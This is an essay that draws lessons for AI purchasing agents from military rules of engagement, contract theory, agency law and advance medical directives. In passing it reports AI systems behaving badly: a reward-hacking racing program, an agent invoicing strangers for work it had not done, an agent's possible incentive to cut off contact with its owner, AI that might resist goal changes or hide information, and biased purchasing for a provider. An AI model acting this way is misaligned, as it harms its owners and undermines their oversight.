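The new emphasis on self-defense after the 1987 attack on USS Stark may have made captains readier to fire, but that alone may not explain why USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The Vincennes was already in a gunfight with Iranian boats, and Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who investigated the Stark attack, had found that the earlier rules also allowed a ship to fire first.

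Neither rule is safe, as a simple example shows. Suppose a captain knows that an approaching plane is either an attacker that will kill 37 sailors or an airliner with 290 people aboard. If the captain counts every life equally, firing saves lives on average only when the chance of an attack is above 290/(290 + 37), or about 89%. If the captain counts each sailor's life as five times as important, the threshold falls to about 61%. The public rules contain no such weighting, so captains have to infer what their superiors would want.

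Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Auto mode's slower check, for example, removes false alarms but lets more overreach through. Better information can reduce both, but only if the crew reads it correctly.

### Two cards in Beirut

In 1982, US Marines went to Beirut as part of a multinational peacekeeping force, with orders to use force only in self-defense. The US Marine Corps' *US Marines in Lebanon 1982-1984* describes repeated drills on their ten rules of engagement, including "what if" sessions.

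On April 18, 1983, a truck bomb destroyed much of the US embassy in Beirut. Marines assigned to guard the embassy's new offices then received a blue card with new rules of engagement that treated an attempt to break through a barrier as a hostile act. The Marines at the airport stayed under the earlier rules, which their commander set out on a white card. Under those rules, they were to call local forces for help and keep their weapons' chambers empty unless an officer ordered otherwise or they needed to act in immediate self-defense. On October 23, a truck bomb destroyed their headquarters at the airport and killed 241 people.

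Within days, the commander of the naval task force asked for permission to fire on speeding vehicles that ignored signals to stop. The European headquarters replied that the original rules already allowed this. Those rules had applied for more than a year, and neither side had noticed that they disagreed about what the rules meant.

The blue card probably made the misunderstanding worse. Marines who saw that it explicitly covered vehicles breaking through barriers could easily conclude that the white card didn't. An AI agent whose owner adds a rule allowing it to return faulty toner might likewise conclude that it can't return faulty paper.

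A Defense Department commission led by retired Admiral Robert Long investigated the bombing. Its *Conclusions and Recommendations* found that the mission statement, the original rules and the two cards had together created a "mind-set" that left the Marines less ready for the attack. But it also blamed two commanders. One had housed about 350 people in one building. The other, that commander's superior, had ordered sentries at four posts not to load their weapons, a stricter rule than the white card's instruction to keep a loaded magazine. The commission faulted the chain of command above them for failing to check security. A House subcommittee also found "very serious errors in judgment" throughout the chain of command, according to Time's *The Marines draw heavy fire for laxity in the Beirut bombing*.

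So many things failed that nobody can say a blue card at the airport would have stopped the truck. A sentry with an unloaded weapon had very little time to act under any rule.

The mission was also unclear. Its stated purpose was "presence", which commanders on the ground took to mean being visible without seeming threatening, and they weighed security measures against that aim. They also believed they had some responsibility for keeping the airport open. Four days after the bombing, President Reagan said on television that guarding the airport was part of the Marines' task, although the military chain of command understood that it was not. A stated purpose can help people handle situations no one foresaw only if they all understand it the same way.

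### Tighter rules in Afghanistan

Afghanistan offers better evidence than any single disaster of whether changing the rules changes what soldiers usually do. In July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, the commander of NATO forces there, issued a directive that limited air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to be, but still allowed troops to defend themselves.

The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted 828 civilians killed by international and Afghan government forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. Almost the entire decline came from a drop in deaths from air strikes, from 552 in 2008 to 171 in 2010. The number of American troops roughly tripled over the same period, so less fighting is an unlikely explanation.

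The drop occurred in the kind of force the directive restricted, which suggests that the directive worked. However, an earlier directive from 2008 had already urged restraint, and there was no similar war without the new limits to compare. Coalition soldiers' deaths also rose. Some troops blamed the restrictions, but the coalition had also grown and was fighting in more dangerous areas.

McChrystal's successor, David Petraeus, kept limits on air strikes in August 2010 but barred lower commanders from adding restrictions without his approval. Local restrictions, such as the Beirut order about unloaded weapons, can make a policy stricter than its author intended.

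### What carries over to AI agents

Some researchers have proposed applying rules of engagement to machines. In 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin described software that would stop an armed robot from firing unless the rules of engagement required it and the laws of war allowed it. Arkin argued that robots could act more cautiously than soldiers because they don't need to protect themselves when unsure of a target. Under US policy, an autonomous weapon that can't stay within its commander's intentions must stop or seek further instructions.

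Arkin's argument works better for office software than for warships. Holding fire on the Stark put its sailors at risk, regardless of any risk to its computers. If the purchasing agent waits a few hours before ordering a printer, the firm loses a little time. Most principals can therefore tell an agent to hold back when it is in doubt, but that instruction would be dangerous to give a frigate captain.

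Human soldiers also have training that a written policy can't replace. In *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* (Martins, 1994), an Army lawyer argues that the military relied too much on a "legislative" model, writing and interpreting rules like statutes. Soldiers under fire act on what practice has taught them. Martins recommends a short set of standing rules, practice with realistic scenarios, and a standard format for adding mission-specific rules.

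Martins gives the example of a soldier in Somalia who killed a fleeing, unarmed civilian. The soldier later claimed to have fired a warning shot, as the rules allowed. A court-martial convicted him of negligent homicide but also found that the rules had been unclear and that the chain of command had been negligent about warning shots.

An AI agent can reread its whole policy before each action, so the policy can be longer than a soldier's card. But the disagreement over Beirut's rules also involved headquarters staff, who had time to read them carefully. To look for such misunderstandings, the owner could hold a "what if" session before giving the agent a payment card, describing ten possible orders, including the $900 machine sold in two parts, and asking which it would place. This tests how the agent interprets the policy, though it may act differently during a real task.

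Soldiers also share a moral sense with their commanders and know that a court-martial may judge what they do. A developer can train a model to refuse some harmful actions whatever its instructions, but a model has no career to lose. Even with people, discipline can teach an unintended lesson. The officers who held their fire on the Stark lost their careers, while the captain of the Vincennes did not, and other captains could conclude that the Navy punished failing to fire more harshly than firing by mistake. Similarly, if a developer's training penalizes unfinished tasks more heavily than overreach, the model will probably learn to read its permissions broadly.

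Rules of engagement depend on a chain of command that can explain and revise them. Cole and colleagues require commanders who find their rules unclear to seek clarification immediately. This works only if people recognize the problem and want an answer. In *They Came in Peace*, veterans told the American Legion that Marines in Beirut had to radio for permission before returning fire. One unit started making sure its radios didn't work, so that the most senior Marine present could decide. An AI agent that gains authority whenever its owner is unreachable could have a similar incentive to cut off contact, so software outside the agent should determine whether the owner can be reached.

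## When the instructions are silent: incomplete contracts and the right to decide the rest

A naval commander whose rules are unclear can ask headquarters, but when a contract between two companies doesn't cover what has happened, neither can give the other orders, so they have to negotiate or go to court. Economists and lawyers have spent decades studying who should decide what an agreement leaves open. Two of them, Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, won the 2016 economics prize for research that, according to the Nobel Prize's *Contract Theory* (2016), helps explain how contracts deal with conflicting interests.

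### Why contracts have gaps

A complete contract would set out what each party must do, and what it gets, in every possible situation. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) show how far even a simple agreement falls short of this, using the example of a farmer who promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties presumably don't mean to require delivery if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten, but they haven't written that down.

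Some gaps in a contract are oversights. Others exist because an event is too unlikely to justify paying a lawyer to write a clause for it, or because no court could check the facts. People also leave gaps on purpose. They may expect to know more later, or one of them may want to hide something. For example, a supplier who asks for a clause on late deliveries reveals that it expects to be late.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people who design AI systems face the same problem. A designer gives the system a reward function, a formula that scores its actions, and the formula leaves things out. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle around the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race. The reasons for such failures closely match the reasons for gaps in contracts:

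| Reason for the gap | In a contract | In an AI's reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of it | A hurricane destroys the crop | The system causes harm its designer never considered |
| Covering it costs too much | Lawyers' time | Engineers' time |
| Nobody can describe or check it | A court can't tell how carefully the farmer worked | No known method can teach it |
| More information will come | The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward |
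| Someone else can decide later | A court fills the gap | A third party fills the gap |
| Somebody gains from the gap | A party hides what it knows | The designer withholds data to improve learning, or the system hides information to protect its reward |

They call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", which means designers should plan for them. Part of their advice comes from a 1991 paper by Holmström and Paul Milgrom. If a school pays teachers by test scores, teachers may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. The owner of the small firm could make a similar mistake by telling the purchasing agent to get the lowest price per cartridge. The agent might buy toner that clogs the printer. A vaguer instruction to pay sensible prices could do less damage.

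### Who decides the rest

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. They define owning an asset as holding the residual rights over it. In their example, a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies of a book and then learns that a second print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't mention a second run, whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print it.

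Suppose the second run would earn $10,000 after printing costs, but only if the publisher has already spent $6,000 on promotion. The contract can't require good promotion, because no court could judge it. If the printer owns the press, it can refuse to print until the publisher shares the gain. An even split would give the publisher $5,000, which is less than the promotion would cost, so it doesn't promote the book and nobody earns anything. If the publisher owns the press, it keeps the $10,000 and comes out $4,000 ahead after paying for promotion.

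Suppose instead that the second run depends on $4,000 of careful work the printer must do on the press beforehand. A printer who owns the press gets $5,000 and does the work. If the publisher owned the press, it could hire someone else to run it and keep the whole gain, so the printer wouldn't do the work. The residual rights should therefore go to the party whose choices outside the contract most affect the joint result.

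In a standing policy, "ask about anything else" leaves the residual right to decide with the owner, while "use your judgment about anything else" gives it to the agent. Grossman and Hart's reasoning doesn't show which is better for an AI agent, because the agent won't work harder in the hope of a larger share later. Their reasoning applies better to the companies around the agent. For example, the purchasing agent might log in to a supplier's website through the owner's account, although the supplier wrote its terms for human customers.

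In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) model this as a bargain between the user, the company that provides the agent and the platform that runs the website. They divide the gains by the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over every order in which the three could join. If automated ordering is worth $90 a month and the platform can block the agent, all three parties must cooperate and each gets $30. If the user has a right to send an agent, and the user and provider could earn $60 without the platform's cooperation, they get $40 each and the platform gets $10. A provider that would have to spend $35 a month adapting its agent to the website would do so only if the user had that right.

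But a provider with guaranteed access has too little reason to prevent harm to the platform or its other customers. Zhang and Xu therefore propose that a platform must admit agents that meet conditions it can verify, such as having the user's authorization and keeping records for auditors, and may refuse the rest. Their simulations illustrate this trade-off but don't estimate its size for any real platform.

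### The right to decide without the facts

A principal can hold the right to decide and still have little influence on what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. A principal who knows little about the options does best to approve whatever a well-informed subordinate suggests, provided their aims are similar enough, because overruling the subordinate could lead to a worse outcome.

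In their model, the principal learns enough to choose with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*. The principal's favourite project is worth 1 to the principal, and the agent's favourite is worth α on average. Before the cost of gathering information, a principal who keeps formal authority gets *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α, and one who gives it away gets *e*α + (1 − *e*)*E*. The difference is *eE*(1 − α), so formal authority matters only when both are informed and want different things.

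Suppose the firm's owner understands 20% of decisions well enough to choose, the agent understands 90%, and α is 0.8. The owner gets 0.776 by keeping the formal right and 0.740 by giving it away. If the owner understands only 5% of decisions, keeping the right adds only 0.009. This may partly explain why Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission prompts. Someone who can't judge a command but trusts the agent has little reason to refuse it. It doesn't explain why testers approved commands they could have recognized as dangerous just by reading them.

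Real authority shifts to subordinates when their supervisor has a heavy workload or decisions are urgent. A person in charge of fifty agents may have formal authority over everything the agents do but actually decide very little of it.

With human subordinates, the principal may gain by giving up the formal right, because people who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good options. If keeping the right reduced *e* from 0.9 to 0.7, the owner would get 0.648 instead of 0.776, which is less than the 0.740 from giving it away. An AI agent probably compares prices just as thoroughly whether or not the owner might overrule it, so keeping the formal right has less of a downside, though it doesn't give the owner any more information.

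Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement in which the agent acts without approval and the principal can reverse the decision later, at a cost. If returning a toner order costs $48, the owner would let an order that wasted $20 stand but return one that wasted $100. This works well for purchases the firm can send back, but it won't help once the agent has sent a confidential email.

### The vase

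Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take their main example from a 2016 paper on AI safety by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Later, someone puts a vase of water in its path. The reward function has no term for the vase, so the robot knocks it over.

A person with an equally short contract would walk around the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that the contract includes implied terms from law and custom as well as the written ones. The worker knows that the employer could charge them for breaking the vase or fire them, and that other people would disapprove. The worker may also feel guilty. The employer can rely on all this instead of listing every breakable object.

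One possible fix is to penalize the robot for changing its surroundings, but moving boxes is also a change. Breaking the vase is not always wrong, either. If the boxes hold medical equipment for badly injured patients, few people would care about the vase. But the patients might consider the vase sacred and believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore doubt that anyone could build a community's values into a machine as a fixed list. They conclude that an AI must be able to work out which actions the people around it would condemn, and must count that condemnation against those actions.

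This is different from learning what one principal wants. The firm's owner might not mind if the agent reserved ten delivery slots and canceled nine, but the supplier and its other customers would.

The robot in the example has only its reward function to guide it, whereas today's language models are trained on a vast amount of writing, including writing about broken vases and angry employers. An agent built on one would probably avoid the vase, so part of what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield asked for in 2018 now exists. But an agent can recognize a norm and still break it. The agent that sent strangers invoices for work it hadn't done could almost certainly have explained why this was wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that fines and lost business are hard to apply to a machine. They see more promise in an artificial equivalent of guilt, in which the system assigns a loss to any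 action it expects people to judge wrongful.

### Implied authority

Agency law has a rule for filling gaps in instructions. According to the American Law Institute, an agent has actual authority to take an action if the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it. The test is the agent's reasonable understanding when deciding how to act, according to a passage quoted by Open Casebook. If the firm's owner wrote a purchasing policy in January and mentions in June that money is tight, a reasonable agent would become more careful about spending even though the policy hasn't changed.

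The same teaching materials show how far implied authority might extend. Someone asked to repair a car's brakes doesn't need separate permission to use a half-inch socket, but can't treat the request as approval to open a laboratory and invent new brakes. Ordering the necessary parts falls somewhere in between.

Trans-Lex, a collection of principles of international commercial law, lets an agent do whatever is reasonably necessary for the principal's purposes, unless there are clear signs that the principal granted less authority. Claude Code's auto mode is stricter about actions it has blocked as dangerous, and the user has to authorize those specifically. Courts can be more generous because a human agent who oversteps may have to pay compensation.

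Riedl and Desai illustrate this with an agent who has to send a document by overnight mail and may spend up to $100. The principal hasn't named a delivery service. UPS charges $95 and the US Postal Service charges $75, but the agent can reasonably choose UPS if the Postal Service has been unreliable lately. If the agent spends $150 without authority, they owe the extra $50.

The right choice can also depend on events the principal hasn't considered. Riedl and Desai describe an agent that buys groceries just after a bird flu outbreak has raised the price of eggs. The instruction "Get the best price" doesn't settle whether the household would rather pay a lot or go without. In one real case, a shopping agent paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees.

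The duty of loyalty fills another kind of gap. Suppose an AI shopping agent may spend up to $500 and finds the same item for $425 and $450. It buys the $450 one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the limit, but a human agent who did this would be breaking the law. Even if an AI agent has no interests of its own, the company that runs it does, and the user may never find out about the cheaper offer.

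Implied authority can bind a principal to terms the principal never saw. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which roofers ordered, opened and installed packages of shingles for homeowners. The packages carried contract terms, and the court held that those terms bound the homeowners. A firm's owner can expect a similar argument if a purchasing agent clicks "I agree" on a supplier's website.

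### Predicting the missing term

If an agent is supposed to act on a reasonable understanding of its instructions, it matters how well a language model can guess what a document leaves out. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested this with real contracts. They hid a clause the parties had agreed on, described a dispute it would settle, and asked readers to choose among four possible outcomes. In one case, an injured worker hired a law firm for a share of any settlement, then accepted $60,000 from the employer a day later without consulting the firm. The hidden clause entitled the firm to its full fee.

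Across three such disputes, 465 members of the public chose correctly 55% of the time, and 48 lawyers and judges 59% of the time. Six language models averaged 88%. On a set of 119 contracts, almost all from 2025 and 2026, the models scored 87%.

Much of this success came from knowing what contracts usually contain. When the models saw only the title of each of the first three contracts, they still got 68% right. In the larger set, they recovered 94% of the clauses that followed the market or legal default but only 60% of those that reversed it. The models must also have used the rest of the contract, because always choosing the default would have got almost all of the reversed clauses wrong. All six models missed the same five clauses, and an AI-assisted review found that each reversed a default. On two of them, all six chose the same wrong answer, so asking a second model may not reveal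 a mistake.

The models were also better at the main point than at the details. Each of the three original disputes had a follow-up question, and the models answered both the main question and the follow-up correctly about 54% of the time. In a dispute over unwanted bottles, the hidden clause let the manufacturer charge either the current price or the cost of materials and storage. The models answered the main question correctly in 84 runs but never identified the right price. Most chose the contract price, which appeared prominently elsewhere in the document.

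The parties had actually agreed on every clause in the test. Arbel and Hoffman point out that a real contract may omit a term for other reasons. Sometimes the parties disagreed and chose not to settle the matter, so there is no shared intention to recover. They suspect that most contract disputes in court involve such disagreement or gaps the parties didn't want a judge to fill. They want judges to treat a model's prediction as evidence that both sides can challenge, and suggest that parties name a model in the contract before any dispute arises.

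A standing policy avoids some of these difficulties because one person usually writes it, so its gaps aren't points that two parties failed to agree on. But the small firm's policy is only a few lines long and gives the agent much less guidance than a commercial contract would, so the agent would have to rely mostly on what typical owners want. This suits an owner with typical preferences, but not one who would rather run out of paper for a day than buy from a particular chain.

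Owners should therefore use the space in a policy for preferences that an outsider wouldn't expect. They could find these by adapting Arbel and Hoffman's test, hiding one line of a draft at a time and asking the agent what it would do. If the agent keeps guessing correctly, the line probably adds little. The owner should still keep any ban on a disastrous action, since the harm from one wrong guess could outweigh years of benefit from a shorter policy.

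### Where the comparison with contracts fails

The firm's owner can change an AI agent's instructions without bargaining with it or paying it, whereas a printer can demand a share of the profit before agreeing to a second run. Gaps in an agent's policy should therefore be cheaper to repair than gaps in a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the possibility that a much more strategic AI would resist changes to its goals, so that people would in effect have to offer it something in return for accepting them.

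A more immediate problem is that Grossman and Hart assume the parties can renegotiate at no cost once they see what has happened. That assumption fails when the printer breaks while the owner is on a flight. The agent then needs a fallback written in advance, or it has to work out what the owner would want.

Incentives don't carry over well to AI either. Economists sometimes recommend selling the firm to the agent. A manager who buys the business for a fixed sum keeps all the later profit, which gives them an incentive to make good decisions that no contract could describe. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an equivalent for AI, which is to reward a system for the success of the whole business as well as its own task. For example, Google's photo software once labeled Black people as gorillas. Including a penalty for bad publicity in the system's reward would have created an incentive to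 avoid that error.

But they also say that selling the firm to a robot amounts to giving it the true human utility function, a complete account of what people value. If designers knew how to do that, they wouldn't have a gap to fill. A partial version would leave new gaps, because publicity measures only harm that people notice and complain about.

Selling the firm also works only if the buyer can pay for it and absorb a loss. Aghion and Tirole's agent is more like an AI agent, because its wage can't fall below zero and it doesn't respond to money. If an AI agent spends $150 on the overnight delivery, nobody can collect the extra $50 from it. Riedl and Desai expect banks to reverse many mistaken purchases, but a reversal only moves the loss, often to the seller. If the purchase isn't reversed, the owner pays unless the agent's developer has agreed to.

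An owner who writes "use your judgment about anything else" lets the agent decide but still bears any loss that results. The owner can limit that loss by delegating only those unforeseen decisions whose worst result the firm could easily afford. A $40 monthly software licence that the firm can cancel at any time would qualify. The same licence with a five-year commitment would cost $2,400, so the agent should leave that decision to the owner.

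## Instructions for when the principal can no longer be asked: advance directives

Advance directives are standing policies for patients who may never be able to correct a doctor's decision, such as those with severe brain damage. The firm's owner, by contrast, can correct at least some of what the agent did about the printer after getting off the plane. Advance directives show how much a written policy can do once its author can no longer explain or change it.

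### Three ways to leave instructions

A living will states which treatments a patient would accept or refuse. A durable power of attorney for health care names a proxy to decide for the patient. *Advance Care Planning* (Carr and Luth, 2017) describes these two documents and a newer one, Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment (POLST). A clinician completes a POLST form with a seriously ill patient, and the form then counts as a medical order.

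| Document | What the patient settles | What others still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Living will | Treatments to give or withhold in certain conditions | Whether the patient is in such a condition, and what the words mean |
| Power of attorney | Who decides | Almost everything about treatment |
| POLST | A few specific treatments, such as resuscitation | Anything the form doesn't list |

An ambulance crew can act on a POLST form within seconds, but someone must first interpret a living will. Many patients combine a living will with a proxy. The *Position statement of the Brazilian Society of Nephrology* provides for proxies to decide in unforeseen situations, which it calls gaps. It requires them to follow the patient's presumed will, so they must infer from the patient's values what the patient would have wanted.

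Advance directives can omit even decisions that patients could easily have foreseen. According to ASN's *Kidney Failure Patients' Advance Directives Often Inadequately Address End-of-Life Decisions* (2016), about half of the dialysis patients in one study had advance directives, but only 3% had addressed how to manage their dialysis at the end of life.

### Why living wills often fail

In *Enough*, Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) argued that American public policy should stop promoting living wills. Living wills work only if people write them, know what they will want, state it clearly and get the document to the hospital, and if somebody there understands and follows it. Fagerlin and Schneider reviewed the evidence on these five conditions and concluded that none was met.

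Only about 18% of Americans had a living will at the time. People's treatment choices also depended heavily on how researchers worded the question. In one study, 201 older people chose a treatment 12% of the time when the description was negative, 30% when it was positive, and 18% when it came from a real directive.

People also state rules more broadly than they mean them. *Advance Care Planning (ACP) vs. Advance Serious Illness Preparations and Planning (ASIPP)* describes a fit older woman who insisted she would never want to be "on machines", but became much less sure when asked about using them temporarily with a good chance of recovery.

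Form designers have tried several solutions to this problem. Early living wills expressed wishes too general for doctors to apply. The detailed questionnaires that replaced them asked about more treatments than patients could understand. Some designers then turned to "values histories", in which patients describe their beliefs and others work out what those beliefs imply. Fagerlin and Schneider doubt that anyone can draw useful conclusions from such general statements.

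Living wills often don't make it into the patient's hospital chart. In a review of the charts of 182 patients who had completed one, only 16% contained the form. An AI agent largely avoids this problem because software can load the owner's policy into every session.

But the agent still has to recognize when a rule applies, and that is hard even for experts. *Translation of patients' advance directives in intensive care units* describes a study of 477 patients who died in intensive care at a German university hospital. Only 13% had directives. The clinicians judged that half of these didn't apply because the patient's condition didn't match the one described. Researchers who later reviewed the records found a match for 89% of the patients with directives. The reviewers had an advantage because they knew that all the patients had died, while a doctor treating someone with pneumonia doesn't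 yet know whether the illness will be fatal.

A large American trial, SUPPORT, tested better communication as a remedy. Connors, Dawson and colleagues, in *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (1995), first observed 4,301 patients at five teaching hospitals. Only 47% of physicians knew when their patients preferred to avoid resuscitation. The researchers then enrolled another 4,804 patients and randomly assigned groups of physicians to usual care or to a communication program. Physicians in the program received estimates of each patient's prognosis, and a trained nurse talked with patients, families and staff about what the patient wanted.

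The program had no significant effect on any of its five targets, which included physicians' knowledge of patients' wishes, the timing of orders not to resuscitate, and pain. About 40% of patients in the program discussed resuscitation with their physicians, compared with 37% of the others. SUPPORT tested a whole program, so its failure doesn't show that a clear living will is useless. *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* considers many possible explanations, including that physicians ignored the nurses too readily and that improving individual decisions was the wrong approach.

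### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

Even if a directive doesn't settle a decision, it might help a relative work out what the patient would want. Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, tested this with 401 outpatients aged 65 or older and the people they had chosen to decide for them, mostly spouses and children. These surrogates predicted whether the patient would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in nine illnesses.

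The researchers randomly divided the pairs into five groups. In one group, the surrogates made their predictions without a directive. In the other four, they first read a directive the patient had completed, about either specific medical scenarios or general values. In two of these four groups, they also discussed it with the patient. Neither reading nor discussing the directive significantly improved accuracy for any illness or treatment. But discussion made some pairs feel that the surrogate understood the patient better, which could make a surrogate overconfident.

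Most of the surrogates had probably known the patient for decades, so the directive may have told them little new. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a study in which living wills did help emergency room doctors, who had never met the patients. An AI agent in its first week with a new owner is more like an emergency doctor than a spouse, so a written policy could help it more than the surrogate results suggest.

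*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted patients' preferences correctly 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them.

Patients don't predict their own later preferences much better. Fagerlin and Schneider cite an analysis of 11 studies in which patients' preferences about life-sustaining treatment stayed the same 71% of the time, over periods as short as two years. The two percentages come from different studies and aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a spouse's guess today may be about as reliable as the patient's own answer from two years ago.

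### How much preferences change

Reviews seem to disagree about whether end-of-life preferences are stable. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found that in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences were stable. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, found that in 10 of 25 newer studies, more than half of patients changed their goals or preferences.

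Much of the difference may come from how often researchers interviewed patients. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change, and studies with more interviews found more unstable patients. Suppose each patient has a 15% chance of changing their mind between one interview and the next. After two interviews, 15% of patients would count as unstable, but after seven, 62% would (1 − 0.85⁶). Murali and colleagues also included preferences about where to die, whereas Auriemma and colleagues excluded studies that looked only at these.

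An old directive can still be right after a patient has a change of mind. In one study that Fagerlin and Schneider describe, patients' desire for life-sustaining treatment fell after a stay in the hospital but had almost recovered three to six months later. A doctor who followed a patient's wishes at the low point might have withheld treatment that the patient would soon have wanted again. Auriemma and colleagues found that refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it, so doctors have more reason to rely on an old refusal than on an old request.

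### Evidence that directives change care

Some studies suggest that directives work. *Advance directives and outcomes of surrogate decision making before death* (2010), by Maria Silveira and colleagues, used interviews with people who had known 3,746 Americans who died at 60 or older. About 30% of the deceased needed a treatment decision near the end of life but couldn't make it themselves, and two-thirds of this group had advance directives. Of those who asked for limited care in a living will, 83% received it, and 97% of those who asked only for comfort care received that. People with living wills were also much less likely to receive all possible treatment than people without them.

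These figures don't prove that the documents caused the difference. People who write living wills may also have relatives who are more willing to stop treatment, and the researchers relied on what those relatives and others remembered. ASN's *Many Kidney Failure Patients Lack Advance Directives Near the End of Life* (2017) reports a similar pattern among nursing home residents with kidney failure. Nearly all of those who had limited their treatment in a directive received care that matched it.

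According to *Advance care planning (ACP) to promote receipt of value-concordant care*, most American hospitals give life-prolonging care unless there are written instructions not to. A directive that limits treatment can therefore change a patient's care more than one that requests every treatment.

*What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?*, by the physicians Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021), started a wider dispute about the practice, which includes discussing and recording a patient's wishes and choosing a proxy. The paper cites an overview of 80 systematic reviews that found no evidence that planning makes care more likely to match patients' goals. It also cites five later randomized trials, the largest with 12,479 nursing home residents, that found no meaningful benefit.

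They explain that planning succeeds only if eight steps all go right, from patients knowing their goals to health systems providing the care. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would succeed only 43% of the time. They recommend that patients choose a proxy and that doctors get better at discussing decisions when they arise. They also warn that a document can replace a conversation that was still possible. During the COVID-19 pandemic, overwhelmed hospitals made some treatment decisions from written directives instead of talking to patients or their surrogates.

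Supporters of planning accept some of this. In *Response to Morrison, Advance Directives/Care Planning*, Montgomery, Hickman and colleagues shared the disappointment in the research that Morrison had expressed in an earlier editorial, but rejected Morrison's conclusion. In *What Clinicians and Researchers Should Know About the Evolving Field*, McMahan, Hickman and Sudore (2024) argue that inconsistent definitions and measurements have contributed to the mixed results, and that planning has grown from filling in forms into a process that continues through life. When GeriPal, a podcast on geriatrics and palliative care, brought the two sides together, they agreed on more than the hosts had expected.

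Part of the disagreement is about what planning is for. *Reimagining and rebranding advance care planning* reports that planning led to care that matched patients' goals only in studies of people who were about to die, and proposes renaming it "Advance Care Preparation." Preparing a family to decide later may well be worthwhile, but it is a different aim from deciding in advance. The evidence for fixed instructions is best when death is close and the patient knows which decisions are coming.

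### How literally people want to be followed

Most of these studies treat any departure from a patient's stated wishes as a failure. In *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?* (1992), Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues interviewed 150 dialysis patients to find out whether they agreed. The patients first decided whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They were then asked how much leeway their doctor and surrogate should have to override that decision if this was in the patient's best interests.

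Of the patients, 39% would give no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete leeway. A hospital that always followed directives literally would be stricter than 61% of them wanted, while one that always let doctors and families decide would be looser than 69% wanted. Two patients could therefore sign identical directives but want opposite things from their doctors and families, and nobody would know unless the patients were also asked how much leeway to allow.

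The study was small and the situation was imaginary. Asking about the patient's "best interests" may also have made leeway sound attractive, since few people object to what is best for them. Even so, 39% refused any leeway. These patients presumably saw a directive as a way to stop other people from judging what was best for them, while the 31% who gave complete leeway wanted others to make that judgment.

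When researchers gave patients only two choices, even more preferred to leave the decision to others. In SUPPORT, 78% preferred that their family and physician make the final decision about resuscitation rather than follow the patient's stated preferences. In a related study called HELP, 71% did. Patients also care who gets this discretion. In *Dialysis patients' preferences for family-based advance care planning* (1999), 50% had discussed end-of-life care with relatives but only 6% with physicians. *Development of a Dementia-Focused End-of-Life Planning Tool* notes that some people with dementia state their wishes aloud but not in writing because they don't want to limit their proxy's options.

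This is easy to adapt for an AI agent, because an owner can say how strictly to read each rule. The small firm's owner might write that the $500 limit has no exceptions but that the agent may buy from outside the list of preferred suppliers when it has a good reason. Without such a note, the agent has to guess which rules allow exceptions.

British prime ministers face a similar choice about nuclear weapons. On taking office, each writes a letter to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-missile submarines, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. The contents are secret, but the reported options are to retaliate, to hold fire, to place the submarine under an ally's command, or to let the commander decide, which gives complete leeway over a decision that could kill millions of people. Because the letter covers a single event, it avoids much of the vagueness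 of a living will. But the commander must first establish that the government is gone, reportedly by checking, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. Officials destroy the letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office, so no commander ever acts on a former prime minister's instructions.

### Margo

A patient with dementia can still have wishes after losing the ability to make medical decisions, and these may conflict with their advance directive. The best-known example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the medical student Andrew Firlik described in 1991. She read mysteries but jumped around in the book from day to day, and she painted much the same picture again and again. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

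In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed a directive years earlier refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Dworkin argued that respecting her means following the directive.

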